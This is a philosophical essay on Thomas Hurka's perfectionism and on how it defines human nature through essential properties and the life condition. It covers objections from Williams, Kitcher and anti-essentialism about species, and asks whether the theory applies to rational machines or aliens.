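# Perfectionism Based on Essential Human Properties, and Whether It Applies to Minds That Are Not Human

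## What it means to base the good life on human nature

Perfectionism is a family of theories in moral philosophy about what makes a life good. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) defends an influential modern version, in which a good human life develops to a high degree the properties essential to human beings. These are the properties that nothing could lack and still be human. Hurka counts three: a functioning body, theoretical rationality (the capacity to form and organise beliefs on the basis of evidence) and practical rationality (the capacity to form, organise and carry out intentions). Reasoning well is therefore part of a good human life because humans are essentially rational. This raises the question of what perfectionism implies for a being that reasons better than any human but is not human, such as an animal of another intelligent species or an artificial system. Its life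 might be better than ours by the same measure, something else might be good for it, or a theory based on human nature might not apply to it at all.

### Narrow and broad perfectionism

The word "perfectionism" has a broad and a narrow sense, and it is much harder to say whether the narrow one applies to nonhuman minds. Hurka (2014), in *On Normative Ethics*, describes a broad perfectionist as someone who wants us to promote states such as knowledge and achievement, either alongside pleasure and satisfied desire or instead of them. A narrow perfectionist adds that these states are good because they develop properties fundamental to human nature. Narrow perfectionists are therefore also broad ones, but they are usually contrasted with broad perfectionists who don't make this further claim. Hurka (2021), in the encyclopedia article *Perfectionism*, lists the goods that perfectionists have historically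 included: knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals.

In *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007), Steven Wall draws nearly the same distinction, between "human nature perfectionism" and "objective goods perfectionism". He thinks that perfectionists who appeal to human nature need an account of it that picks out plausible goods and explains why they are good, and that those who offer only a list of goods need to explain why it includes some things and not others.

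Both sorts of perfectionist disagree with hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself, and with desire theorists, who hold that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, or what she would want under suitable conditions. Suppose a woman spends ten years mastering Babylonian law, gets little pleasure from it and wishes throughout that she were doing something else. A hedonist would count only the pleasure she had as good in itself, and a desire theorist would count the ten years as good for her only if they satisfied some desire. A perfectionist would hold that her understanding is good even if it brought her no pleasure and satisfied no desire. Perfectionists can still value pleasure. Wall allows that some perfectionist goods may be experiences, and Hurka later accepted pleasure as a further good that perfectionism does not explain.

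A non-human mind that reasons better than humans poses little difficulty for a broad perfectionist, who holds that goods such as knowledge are valuable whether or not anyone wants them. None of these goods is obviously limited to one species, and some perfectionists already believe that great achievements in art and science have value beyond what they do for human lives. A narrow perfectionist values knowledge because it develops human nature, so she has to decide whether it is also valuable in minds that don't have that nature.

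The narrow view is also the one with the long history. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle starts from the agreed but nearly empty answer that the highest good is happiness. To fill it in, he asks whether human beings have a function, or characteristic activity, as flute players and sculptors do. A good flute player is one who plays well. Humans share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with other animals, so by elimination their characteristic activity is one that involves reason. A good human being does this well, so the human good is excellent rational activity. Aquinas took the argument into Christian theology. Marx looked for the human essence in free and conscious productive work, and T. H. Green, a Victorian idealist at Oxford, looked for it in what Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity* describes as a capacity for moral, deliberative agency. Hurka encountered this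 tradition as a student, through Aristotle, Leibniz and Hegel, and thought that the American logician Saul Kripke's work on essential properties could make it respectable again. The resulting book has eight chapters on a theory of goods that, Hurka notes, one could also defend without appealing to human nature, and three on human nature, about which he has since become more doubtful.

### Good, and good for someone

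Philosophers now mostly treat perfectionism as a theory of well-being, an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Dale Dorsey defines it this way in *Three Arguments for Perfectionism* (2010). PhilPapers, a bibliography of philosophy, lists Hurka's book among the key works on well-being, with a note that Hurka takes its subject to be the objectively good life rather than well-being.

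Hurka has insisted on this for decades. In *‘Good’ and ‘Good for’*, Hurka (1987) defined "good" as what everyone ought morally to desire and pursue, found four different meanings in "good for", and called the phrase "the curse of moral philosophy". Hurka (2020) makes a fuller case in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, but grants that the phrase has many harmless uses. "Regular oil changes are good for a car" just describes an effect. "Good for you" can mean that something is good and is a state of you, that it suits your abilities, or that you in particular have reason to want it. Hurka objects only to the idea that goodness-for-someone is an irreducible kind of value, separate from plain goodness.

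Hurka argues that a separate value of being "good for" a person would add nothing to what is simply good. Suppose one moralist thinks that we should promote what is simply good, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. Another thinks that we should promote what is simply good and that only pleasure is simply good. Both promote the same thing on the same basis, so the first moralist's middle step makes no difference. Requiring the good to stand in some relation to the person, for instance by satisfying her desires, would not distinguish the two values, because plain goodness can also rest on a relation, as when knowledge relates a belief to the world. The value itself, and not only its basis, might be relative to the person, but Hurka finds that nobody has explained what this would mean.

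One of Hurka's examples concerns comparisons between kinds of being. Richard Kraut, who does believe in goodness-for, holds that plants, animals and humans all flourish by developing their capacities, and that someone who can save either a plant or a human should save the human. Suppose the plant and the human have each developed to 80 per cent of their own maximum. They are equal by that measure, so preferring the human requires thinking that her capacities are somehow higher. Hurka thinks this is already close to a judgement about what is simply better. If he is right, percentages of each being's own maximum cannot by themselves rank beings of different kinds.

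Several philosophers think that perfectionists confuse perfection with well-being. L. W. Sumner objected that equating a person's good with the development of her nature mistakes being a fine specimen for being well off. Haybron, in *Well-Being and Virtue*, attributes much of perfectionism's appeal to this confusion. The objection has force against a perfectionist theory of well-being, since people sometimes live admirably in ways that leave them worse off. It is much weaker against Hurka, whose perfectionism doesn't depend on the claim that excellence benefits the person who has it.

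Von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), regards the dispute as largely one of labels, since Hurka is plainly interested in the same questions as the well-being theorists, so all the rival theories can be stated in either vocabulary. That is probably fair for human beings, because people who know and achieve things also enjoy and suffer. But another kind of being might form true, well-supported beliefs and carry out long plans, yet feel nothing and find nothing attractive. Many writers on well-being accept Peter Railton's condition that nothing can be good for someone unless she would have some favorable attitude toward it. By that test, this being has no welfare. Whether its knowledge is an excellence is a separate question, and defining perfectionism as a theory of well-being would settle it in advance.

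Hurka's argument does not show that such a being would have excellence, and another of his distinctions suggests that more would be needed to show it. He distinguishes goods that improve the world only by improving a life from goods that improve the world directly. Thomas Nagel held that an intellectual advance has value simply by existing somewhere in the species, which Hurka takes to mean that it doesn't matter who proves a theorem. An unfeeling theorem-prover might produce much value of this kind without having a good life, or even a life in the relevant sense. Perfectionist goods are supposed to be parts of a good life, so the value of the theorems would not be enough to show that the theorem-prover had excellence.

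### The parts of the theory

Dorsey separated three components in theories of this type, and von Kriegstein sets them out formally. The first is a principle that connects nature with value by stating that developing and exercising a capacity central to human nature is good for the person who does it. Hurka would say only that this is good, not that it is good for that person. The second component is an account of which capacities are central, made up of a test for centrality and a list of the capacities that pass it. The third is an account of what it is to develop and exercise a capacity.

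Hurka counts a property as part of human nature if it is essential to humans and depends on their being living things, a restriction he calls the life condition. Theoretical rationality, for example, meets this test. Developing it to a high degree means, roughly, holding many true and justified beliefs that stand in complex relations to one another. The perfectionist principle therefore implies that a life with a great deal of such knowledge is to that extent a good one.

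The principle is itself a moral claim. Hurka proposed that whatever human nature turns out to contain is worth developing, and left the question of what it contains to the other parts of the theory. A critic could therefore accept every factual claim about human nature and still reject the principle. The perfectionist George Sher pointed out that this division also risks circularity, because one cannot hold both that an activity is valuable because it exercises a fundamental capacity and that the capacity is fundamental because exercising it is valuable. On von Kriegstein's reading, Hurka allows value judgements a limited role in the last part of the theory, since he treats knowledge as the most valuable of several plausible interpretations of what it is to exercise theoretical rationality well.

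Being human could matter in the principle, the test, or the account of development, and it need not matter in all three. In the principle, the word "human" may limit whose development has value. In the test, it determines whose nature the theorist examines. The account of development might contain nothing specifically human, so that one could measure the knowledge of any being that has beliefs, whether or not one thought the result mattered. The usual formulations do not settle where being human matters. Gilabert quotes a three-sentence textbook summary by Guy Fletcher that uses the word "human" in every sentence and mentions no other kind of being. Haji (1996), in *Consequentialist Perfectionism*, reports that Hurka's basic moral principle requires the greatest development of "the nature of all humans at all times", which explicitly covers humans but leaves open what a perfectionist should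 think about other beings.

There are three main ways to read such statements. On the human-only reading, the principle identifies what is good in human beings and has no implications for any other being. On the own-kind reading, the good of any being is to develop what is essential to its kind, so humans are one case among many. On the capacity reading, developing rationality is good in any being that has it, whatever its kind.

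### Having no score and scoring zero

Suppose that the human-only reading is correct and that the superior reasoner is a machine. The principle then does not apply to the machine, so the theory does not imply that the machine's reasoning is worthless. If the machine scored zero, it could be compared with humans, and any human with some developed rationality would have a better life than the machine. A being outside the scope of the principle has no score, so no such comparison follows.

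The difference between scoring zero and having no score can change an average. Hurka's perfectionists promote an overall quantity calculated from the perfection in individual lives, and his book considers both adding and averaging as ways to calculate it. If three people's lives score 60, 70 and 80 on an invented scale, their total is 210 and their average is 70. Adding a being that scores zero leaves the total at 210 but lowers the average to 52.5. Adding a being with no score changes neither figure. An averaging perfectionist who treated having no score as scoring zero would wrongly think she had a reason to prevent such beings from coming into existence.

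If she adds values instead of averaging them, the total is the same whether her theory gives the machine's knowledge a value of zero or leaves it unvalued. But if she holds that its value is exactly zero, she cannot also hold that it is good, whereas if her theory leaves it unvalued, she can consistently add a separate principle, such as the broad perfectionist's claim that knowledge is good wherever it occurs. Hurka made this sort of addition when he accepted pleasure as a good. Until she adds such a principle, she cannot weigh educating a child against improving the machine, because she can put a value only on the child's development.

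## How Hurka decides which properties make up human nature

Humans have many properties, but only some could plausibly belong to human nature in a sense that matters for the good life. Hurka therefore analyses the concept of human nature before he asks what it contains. He considers four definitions. Human nature might consist of the properties that only humans have, those essential to humans, those both essential and unique to humans, or those essential to humans and "conditioned on" their being living things. He adopts the last definition.

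Hurka holds that a definition of human nature fails if it includes properties whose development has no value, whether they are trivial, such as taking up room, or morally repellent, such as cruelty. This wrong-properties objection is harder to answer than the objection that a definition leaves out something valuable. As von Kriegstein points out, a perfectionist can add a missing good separately, as Hurka did with pleasure, but this doesn't help when the theory implies too many goods. Adding pleasure to a theory, for example, doesn't stop it from implying that lighting fires makes a life better. The ideal definition would pick out what Hurka later described as "all and only those properties that are intrinsically worth developing".

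### Properties that only humans have

Aristotle's argument by elimination suggests that human nature consists of whatever is unique to humans. In Gilabert's more exact version, a capacity belongs to human nature if and only if all humans have it and no non-humans do.

The best-known reply comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Morality* (1972), Williams argued that someone who looked without preconceptions for what separates humans from other animals might well end up urging people to spend their time making fire, having sex without regard to season or killing things for fun. Making fire is too trivial to be the basis for a good life, and killing for fun is repellent. The argument works even if reason is also unique to humans, because if uniqueness made reason worth developing, it would make these other activities worth developing too. Gilabert gives the example of willful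 psychological torment, which humans may be the only animals able to inflict.

The examples are disputable, since bonobos mate throughout the year and cats kill mice they don't eat. Gwen Bradford, in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016), doubts that certain features described as uniquely human really are, and counts this against the definition. Even with a corrected list, the definition would still imply, strangely, that we need to study cats to find out whether killing for fun is part of the human good.

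An example suggested by Robert Nozick's work shows why the uniqueness definition is odd. Suppose, as Gilabert puts it, that we discovered beings on a distant planet who could reason as well as we do. Reasoning would no longer be unique to humans, so the definition would imply that it was no longer part of a good human life. If the aliens then died out, reasoning would become part of the human good again, although no human being had changed. A rational machine would have the same effect as the aliens. Aristotle already faced a version of the problem, because he believed that the gods think, and he described contemplation as the activity in which humans most resemble them.

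A defender of uniqueness could revise the view in two ways. She could count only properties that nothing but a human *could* have, so that it wouldn't matter which other beings happen to exist. But another species could presumably have evolved the ability to reason, so this would exclude reasoning. Or she could say that only humans reason to such a high degree. This would answer Gilabert's point that other beings have most human capacities to some extent, but it would make the human good depend on humans remaining the best reasoners. People who spent their lives on philosophy or physics would stop developing their nature as soon as something else reasoned better.

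Defining human nature as whatever is unique to humans also leaves out too much. It excludes the capacity for pleasure, because many animals have it too. For the same reason, it excludes a functioning body, which Hurka wants to include. Bradford, citing Hurka's discussion, sees very little reason for a perfectionist to insist on uniqueness.

### Properties essential to humans

The second definition counts all properties essential to humans as part of human nature, whether or not other beings share them. Hurka takes his notion of essence from Kripke, whose 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity* persuaded many philosophers that things have essential properties and that science can discover them. The metaphysician Kathrin Koslicki reports that her colleagues long commonly understood an essential property as one that a thing must have to exist at all.

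Water is the standard example. People used the word for the stuff in rivers and rain long before chemists discovered that this stuff is H2O. Kripke held that a clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid with an entirely different chemical composition would not be water, but would only resemble it, as iron pyrites resembles gold. H2O that has frozen into a grey block or boiled away as steam is neither clear nor drinkable, but it is still the same substance. Being H2O is therefore essential to water, since nothing could be water without it, while the features by which people recognise water, such as being drinkable, are not essential.

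Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, and no one could have learned this just by thinking about the word "water". The imagined cases then help to show which facts about water could have been different. A perfectionist can therefore hope that human nature is something to investigate, and not just a matter of what we choose to mean by "human".

The same procedure can be applied to human beings by imagining one change at a time. Someone with different hair or only one leg is still human, and so is someone who has never made a fire and doesn't know how. People who mated only in the spring or got no fun from killing would also be human. None of the traits on Williams's list is essential, so the definition excludes them all.

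If Hurka is right that rationality is essential to humans, then something that looks human but has never had any capacity to form a belief or an intention is not human, just as the liquid in the imagined lake is not water. This verdict is much less secure than the one about water. Gilabert thinks that some human beings can't engage in practical reasoning, and if there is even one, practical rationality is not essential to humans. The human case also has no obvious counterpart to H2O, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, evolutionary biology poses serious problems for traditional claims about human nature.

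A property that every human happens to have is not necessarily essential to being human. Every human so far was born in the solar system, but a child born on a ship between the stars would still be human. Hurka's definition concerns what is essential to a kind, which can differ from what is essential to an individual member of it. A bachelor who marries stops being a bachelor but continues to exist, so being unmarried is essential to bachelors as a kind but not to him. Kripke argued that a particular person could not have had different parents, which would make her parentage essential to her but not to humans in general. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because a perfectionist is likely to think that a human, unlike a bachelor, could not stop belonging to the kind and still exist. Whatever is essential to humans in general would then be essential to each of them.

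#### Sharing an essential property

Once the definition no longer requires a property to be unique to humans, human nature can include properties that other things also have. Containing hydrogen, for example, is essential to both water and ammonia. Rationality would therefore still be part of human nature if we discovered rational aliens or built a rational machine.

A property can also be essential to one thing and accidental to another. Containing hydrogen is essential to water but not to a hydrogen balloon, since the same balloon could have held helium. Similarly, rationality might be essential to humans but accidental to a machine that could have run different software, so the two could both be rational without having the same nature.

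On the uniqueness definition, a human and a machine could never share a perfection, because any property they shared would fall outside human nature. The essence definition allows them to share a property that belongs to human nature, but whether developing that property is good in the machine depends on the perfectionist principle, not on the definition.

#### Self-identity and occupying space

The set of essential human properties is still too broad. Every human is necessarily identical with herself and necessarily occupies some space. Gilabert, drawing on Guy Fletcher's survey of the subject, gives the example of being able to block the sun from other people's view, and being good at this doesn't make anyone's life better.

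Self-identity may be harmless because everyone has it to the same degree. If it added value to a life, it would add the same amount to every life, and comparisons between human lives would not change. Occupying space is a worse problem because it comes in degrees. Someone who gains twenty kilograms occupies more space than she did, so on this definition she would seem to have developed her nature further.

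A stricter notion of essence would remove some of these properties. According to Koslicki, metaphysicians later came to question the view that essence is a matter of necessity. The best-known challenge is Kit Fine's *Essence and Modality*, published in 1994, the year after Hurka's book. Socrates necessarily belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates, but Fine thought this membership was not part of what Socrates is. A perfectionist who followed Fine could probably dismiss self-identity on similar grounds. But being a bodily thing does seem to be part of what a human being is, so occupying space would be harder to dismiss, and she would still need a further restriction.

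### Properties both essential and unique

One possible restriction is to bring back uniqueness, so that a property must be both essential to humans and found only in them. This excludes fire-making and killing for fun, which are not essential, and self-identity and occupying space, which stones also have. Rationality meets both requirements if humans are the only rational beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a capacity often valued for being both "essential to and distinctive of human nature".

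If human nature included only properties that distinguish humans from other animals, it would exclude a functioning body, since healthy dogs have one too. Some perfectionists would accept this. Bradford, for example, thinks the senses and digestion matter for well-being only as means to other things. But Hurka counts bodily development as good in itself, so the exclusion is a problem for his theory.

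The more serious problem is that the distant planet example also counts against the combined definition, which still requires a property to be unique to humans. If the beings there can reason, rationality fails the definition even though it is essential to humans. The human good would again depend on who else exists.

Requiring the properties to be unique to humans usefully excludes those that humans share with stones. Unfortunately, it also excludes everything humans share with dogs, and would exclude anything they shared with rational aliens. Hurka's own definition excludes properties that humans share with nonliving things but can include those they share with other living things.

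### The life condition

Hurka keeps the requirement of essence and adds the life condition. Self-identity and occupying space don't depend on being alive, so they drop out. A functioning body does, and so, Hurka thinks, does rationality. If he is right about what is essential to humans, the four definitions give these results:

| Property | Only humans have it | Essential to humans | Essential and unique | Essential and conditioned on life |
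|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identity | No | Yes | No | No |
| Occupying space | No | Yes | No | No |
| Making fire | Yes, if Williams is right | No | No | No |
| A functioning body | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rationality, if only humans are rational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rationality, if another living species is rational | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The life condition doesn't have to exclude every worthless property by itself, because a property must also be essential. Bradford mentions the capacity to suffer hypothermia, which seems to depend on life because only living things can suffer it. Bradford thinks this capacity would almost certainly not be on the perfectionist's list, largely because hypothermia leads to death, which conflicts with the other features on the list. Hurka could answer more simply that the capacity isn't essential, since someone whose body kept its temperature in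 freezing water would still be human.

It is less clear why the condition should concern life in particular. The obvious rationale is that perfectionism is a theory of good lives, so properties unrelated to being alive are irrelevant. But one could instead require properties to depend on humans being animals, which would give much the same list, or on their being conscious, which might exclude parts of bodily functioning. A perfectionist who chose among these conditions by comparing the lists they produced would be relying on a prior view of what is worth developing, and Dale Dorsey has charged that perfectionists tailor their definition to give the right answers. The life condition itself contains no value judgement, but it is harder to say whether Hurka's reasons for adopting it do. Gilabert finds that Hurka vacillates over whether narrowing down human nature is an evaluative exercise,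 though much of Hurka's argument looks for a non-evaluative basis.

### Would a rational machine take rationality out of human nature?

The table leaves out rational beings that are not alive. Suppose a machine forms beliefs based on evidence and carries out long plans, but doesn't grow, metabolise or do anything else that would make a biologist call it alive. This example, which is not Hurka's, shows that the phrase "conditioned on their being living things" is ambiguous.

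On a strict reading, a property is conditioned on life only if nothing non-living could have it. Occupying space fails this test because stones occupy space, and rationality fails too if a machine could be rational without being alive. On an explanatory reading, a property is conditioned on life if humans have it because they are alive. Occupying space still fails, because a human body occupies space as a material object, dead or alive. But rationality passes, since humans can reason only because they are living organisms with working brains, and this remains true whatever machines can do.

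#### What the strict reading costs

The strict reading could remove rationality from human nature before anyone had built a rational machine, because it excludes any property that a non-living thing *could* have. Switching on such a machine would only prove that rationality had never been part of human nature, whereas on the uniqueness definition it would change what human nature contains. An angel would also serve as an example. Aquinas believed in angels, who have intellects but no bodies, and they would not be alive in the biologist's sense either.

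Without rationality, Hurka's list of essential properties would include only a functioning body. His theory would then rank lives by physical condition, although it is meant to explain the value of knowledge and achievement.

A defender of the strict reading could try to avoid this by denying that the machine really has beliefs, perhaps because she thinks that only something with biological needs can care whether what it represents is true. She may be right, but then nobody could say what human nature contains without first settling a large dispute in the philosophy of mind. Alternatively, she could call the machine alive, because anything complicated enough to pursue its own plans counts as alive. The machine would then no longer be a problem for the strict reading, but "living" would mean something close to "rational", and rationality would pass the test more or less by definition.

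She might also describe the essential human property more narrowly, as the rationality of a living organism rather than rationality in general, and no machine can have that. But any property can be narrowed in the same way. Stones can't occupy space as a living organism does, so occupying space in that way would count as part of human nature, and the life condition would exclude nothing.

#### What the explanatory reading costs

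The explanatory reading avoids all this, but it needs an account of what it means to have a property "through" being alive. Kripke's tools are not enough to provide one. Suppose humans have a property through being alive if no human could have it without being alive. Being alive is presumably essential to humans, since a functioning body is, so no human could exist without being alive. Rationality would then pass the test, but so would every other property humans have, including occupying space and self-identity.

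The condition must therefore concern explanation as well as what is possible. One rough test is whether a human body keeps the property after death. A corpse still occupies space and blocks light, but it no longer digests or thinks. This test gives the right result for each of the examples, though it is not a definition.

A further difficulty is how much of the explanation has to come from life. Trees are alive and have no beliefs, so being alive isn't enough to make something rational. Many philosophers of mind think that something is rational because of how its internal states are organised, and that the same organisation could exist in neurons or in silicon. If they are right, life keeps a human brain running but doesn't make it rational. Requiring life by itself to explain a property would then exclude rationality. So the explanatory reading can require only that being alive is part of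 how humans come to have the property. Rationality meets this requirement, but occupying space doesn't, because any lump of matter occupies space whether or not it is alive.

#### Which reading fits Hurka's formula

The wording favours the explanatory reading. In the formula, the properties are conditioned on "their" being living things, where "their" refers to humans. The formula therefore concerns how humans have these properties, whereas the strict reading concerns which properties stones, machines and angels could have. The explanatory reading also fits better with the move away from uniqueness. It would be odd to reject a definition that makes the human good depend on other beings, and then adopt one on which the mere possibility of a reasoning machine could exclude reason from the human good.

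The strict reading is much more precise, though, and it uses only the notions of possibility and necessity that Hurka already needs to talk about essences. His formula allows it. But it would put the most important part of his theory at risk to exclude a few trivial properties, which the explanatory reading also excludes. That is a good reason to interpret him in the explanatory way, even though he would then need to give an account of the explanation involved.

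Even if some machines were rational, rationality would probably still be one of the properties that make up human nature on Hurka's definition. If we applied that definition to the machines themselves, their nature would consist of the properties that are essential to them and conditioned on their being living things. They have no such properties, because they are not alive. Even if their capacity to reason were essential to them and far greater than ours, it would not be part of their nature in Hurka's sense. A perfectionist who wanted to give these machines a good of their own would have to replace the life condition with something else.

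## What the human essence contains, and whether biology leaves room for one

Hurka's account of what human nature contains, which he calls the Aristotelian theory, lists a functioning body, theoretical rationality and practical rationality. Whether each belongs on the list is a question of fact, so the list could be wrong even if the definition of human nature is right. Biology supplies a rival account, on which being human means belonging to the species *Homo sapiens*. Most philosophers of biology deny that species have the kind of essence Hurka needs.

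### The body and two kinds of rationality

Hurka holds that humans essentially have bodies of a particular sort, with muscles, lungs, a gut, a heart and a nervous system that together keep them alive. On this view, an angel could not be human, and neither could a mind running on a computer, however closely its thoughts resembled a person's. The essential property is having working systems at all, but people can develop it to different degrees, as when a runner's heart does the same job as other people's but does it better.

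The other two properties concern the mind, and Hurka's accounts of them are parallel. Both are hard to define in a way that excludes other animals. A cat that hears scratching behind the fridge plausibly believes a mouse is there and intends to catch it. If rationality required only beliefs and intentions like these, it would not distinguish humans from cats.

Hurka has in mind a more sophisticated human ability to form and act on beliefs and intentions about many times and people, and to arrange them in complex hierarchies. Suppose a doctor believes that a disease spreads through dirty water, which explains why the cases cluster along a river, and that explains why one village has so many. She intends to rid the district of the disease within ten years, so she plans to dig wells, and so this morning she is ordering pipe. A cat hunting a mouse has a belief about that one mouse, on which few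 other beliefs depend, and an aim that will last only a minute.

Hurka does not require human nature to be unique to humans, so his view can allow that some apes or crows plan for tomorrow. But it matters how sophisticated he requires a being's beliefs and aims to be. A three-year-old who hides a biscuit for later is closer to a crow than to the doctor. If the threshold is low enough to include her, many animals will share the property, and if it is high enough to exclude the crow, many humans will lack it. Hurka draws the line without referring to species or bodies, so a machine with sufficiently far-reaching and well-organised beliefs and plans would be on the human side.

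### Two ways of finding out what is essential

A survey can't show that rationality is essential to humans and not just very common among them. Hurka instead tests claims about essence against imagined cases, a method he takes from Kripke, and asks which properties figure in the best explanations of what humans do.

Imagined cases gave clear results for hair and fire-making, but they are much less clear for rationality. Suppose explorers found a valley of creatures with bodies just like ours who never, at any age, formed a belief about anything beyond their immediate surroundings or an aim that lasted longer than an afternoon. Hurka's theory implies that they are not human, and some people will agree, but John Locke would not have. He wrote in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that we would still call a creature of our own shape a man if it had no more reason all its life than a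 cat, and that we would consider a parrot that could philosophise just a very intelligent parrot. He kept a separate word, "person", for a thinking being that is aware of itself as the same being at different times.

A chemist can settle a disagreement about whether a liquid is water, but more facts about the valley's inhabitants probably won't settle a disagreement about whether they are human. One person may be using "human" for a kind of animal and the other for a kind of mind, and in that case the imagined example shows only what each of them means by the word.

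The explanatory method may give firmer results. Water's composition explains why it dissolves salt and expands when it freezes, which is part of the reason for thinking that composition essential. Beliefs and intentions might be essential to people for a similar reason. When a woman gets up at five, drives to the airport and flies to Lima, we explain this by saying that she believes her brother is ill there and intends to look after him. Explanations of this form cover a great deal of human behaviour, from buying bread to fighting wars, and hardly any of them would work without the beliefs and intentions.

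Beliefs and intentions seldom explain behaviour without some desire or emotion, such as a woman's love for her brother, so love, fear and envy seem to be as central to the explanations as reason is. A perfectionist might be happy to add love to human nature, but not envy. Identifying the human essence by what explains behaviour also favours rationality over other human properties. White blood cells, for example, explain why humans survive infections much better than intentions do. There may be good reasons to care more about behaviour, but if they concern what matters in a human life, then a value judgement has already helped to pick the essence.

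Even if rationality is central to the explanations, it may not be essential. The woman's beliefs explain her trip whether or not she could have existed without the capacity for belief. Hurka therefore also needs the premise that whatever best explains the behaviour of a kind is essential to that kind. This is plausible for water, since chemists find the same composition in every sample, but less plausible for humans, because not every living human forms beliefs and plans.

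Hurka is no longer sure that this method, "a dispassionate examination of our best explanations of human behaviour", would identify the right properties as essential to humans. If the method does work, it should also work for other beings. If a machine acted because of its beliefs and long-term plans, then by the same reasoning rationality would be essential to machines of that kind.

### Infants and people who never reason

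A newborn has made no plans and weighed no beliefs against evidence, but she is human. So if rationality is essential to humans, it must be something a newborn already has, rather than reasoning itself.

The essential property is better described as the capacity to acquire the ability to reason, just as someone who speaks no Finnish may still be able to learn it. If a human instead had to reason at some time in her life, most infants would qualify, but a baby who died at a week old would not, even though she had this capacity. The capacity would have to come from the individual's own constitution, since otherwise anything that surgeons or engineers could make rational would have it. It is also much less demanding than the property Hurka describes, because a human embryo has it too. A perfectionist can probably accept that, since she values developed rationality and can say that an infant's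 is still undeveloped.

People who never reason are a harder case. Some people have such severe brain conditions that they will never form a plan, and when the cause is genetic, it is difficult to claim that their own constitution would have made them reasoners. As Gilabert reports, Hurka calls individuals who lack the essential properties "almost-human". He thinks we can recognise additional norms for them by extending to them some of the responses we consider appropriate to the features they share with us.

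This saves the claim that humans are essentially rational, but only by denying that some people with human parents are fully human. Gilabert says that the label "leaves an awful taste in the mouth" and considers the indirect procedure unnecessary, because we can simply say that it is good for people to develop whatever valuable capacities they have. A woman who cannot plan may still enjoy music and recognise her sister, and she can develop these capacities whether or not she meets a definition of a human being. The complaint is partly moral, but Hurka's answer is also theoretically weak. Chemists had independent evidence that a liquid resembling water was something else, whereas the main reason for thinking that the woman is not quite human is that the theory requires it.

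Hurka extends perfectionist norms to almost-humans because they share some of our features. If that reason is good enough, it should apply equally to a chimpanzee, or to a machine that shares our theoretical and practical rationality but not our bodies. A perfectionist who wanted to exclude them would have to say that what matters also includes human parentage, which is not on Hurka's list.

### Kitcher's objection

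The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher attacks Hurka's use of essences in *Essence and perfection* (1999). Byron (2000), in *Virtue and the Reductivist Challenge*, summarises Kitcher's argument: objectivist theories, which hold that some things are good regardless of what people want, must explain goodness in a certain way, and they fail by their own standards when they do. Kitcher's main example is Hurka's perfectionism.

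An objectivist who claims that knowledge and achievement are good needs to explain why they are on her list when other things that people do are not. Replying that we judge them to be good explains little. Human nature seems to offer a better explanation, because facts about it do not depend on anyone's values. Hurka's principle can therefore only explain why knowledge is good if we can discover what human nature contains without first asking what is worth developing.

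Kitcher argues that we cannot. Some of his evidence comes from actual human beings who lack the physical properties that Hurka regards as essential, and from others who lack rationality. Gilabert finds these examples forceful. A physical case might be a patient who depends on a ventilator and an artificial heart. Several of her bodily systems no longer work, but nobody would conclude that she had stopped being human.

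Kitcher also argues that our species could evolve to have very little intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy, for example, and in a world with few predators and not much food, people with smaller ones might leave more children. If this happened gradually, each generation could interbreed with the one before it, the population would never have to split, and at no point would human parents have children of another species. There would then be members of *Homo sapiens* who could not reason. Other species could also evolve much greater cognitive powers than they have now. So rationality is not what makes an animal a member of our species, even if something else does.

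If we look for the human essence in our genes instead, we might find a property that all humans necessarily share but nobody has any reason to develop, such as a certain sequence of DNA. For this reason, von Kriegstein lists Kitcher among the main sources of the wrong-properties objection. A perfectionist who excluded the DNA because it is not worth developing would run into the circularity that Sher pointed out.

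Byron observes that the failure of Hurka's theory would not show that every objectivist theory fails, though he thinks it would be uncharitable to accuse Kitcher of generalising so hastily. A broad perfectionist makes no claims about human essence for Kitcher to refute. Hurka also has a partial defence because, as Gilabert notes, he allows perfectionists to revise their ideal in light of considered judgements about its consequences, so he never promised a theory independent of such judgements. The counterexamples are more damaging because they do not depend on any standard of good explanation. If there are, or could be, humans who cannot reason, then rationality is not essential to being human.

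### Species as lineages

Kitcher helped establish the view of species that the evolutionary part of his argument relies on. The biologist Ernst Mayr had earlier attacked the idea that each species has a fixed type, and Okasha reports in *Darwinian Metaphysics* that nearly all biologists and philosophers of biology have accepted this attack. Since the 1980s, philosophers of biology have also rejected Kripke and Hilary Putnam's view that species are natural kinds with inner essences, like water and gold.

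*Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* explains the anti-essentialist view that an organism belongs to its species because of its genealogy, not its intrinsic make-up, such as its genes. Members of a species usually share many genes and visible traits, but these aren't what makes them members. Similarly, several cousins may have the same nose, but having it is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a cousin.

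Biologists disagree about what a species is, and a count in 1997 found at least twenty-eight definitions. Some emphasise that a species does not breed with outsiders, some that it occupies its own ecological niche, and some that it includes all the descendants of a common ancestor. The biologist Kevin de Queiroz identified an idea common to them all, that a species is a separately evolving lineage. A lineage is a sequence of populations linked as ancestors and descendants. The definitions differ over what makes a lineage separate.

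If this is right, then beings who evolved on a distant planet with the same genes and thoughts as us would not be *Homo sapiens*, because they would share no ancestors with us. A child of human parents would be *Homo sapiens* even if the child could never form a belief. So if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for being human.

If the property essential to all humans were having the right ancestors, Hurka's theory would have very little content. Nobody can develop that property to a high degree, since no one is more descended from the early humans than anyone else. Perhaps something of the body would also be essential, because every member of the lineage is a living organism. But an organism could be born into the lineage with no working lungs or gut, so even Hurka's physical property would shrink to little more than being alive. The perfectionist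 principle could remain unchanged, but it would no longer imply that knowledge or achievement is good in anyone.

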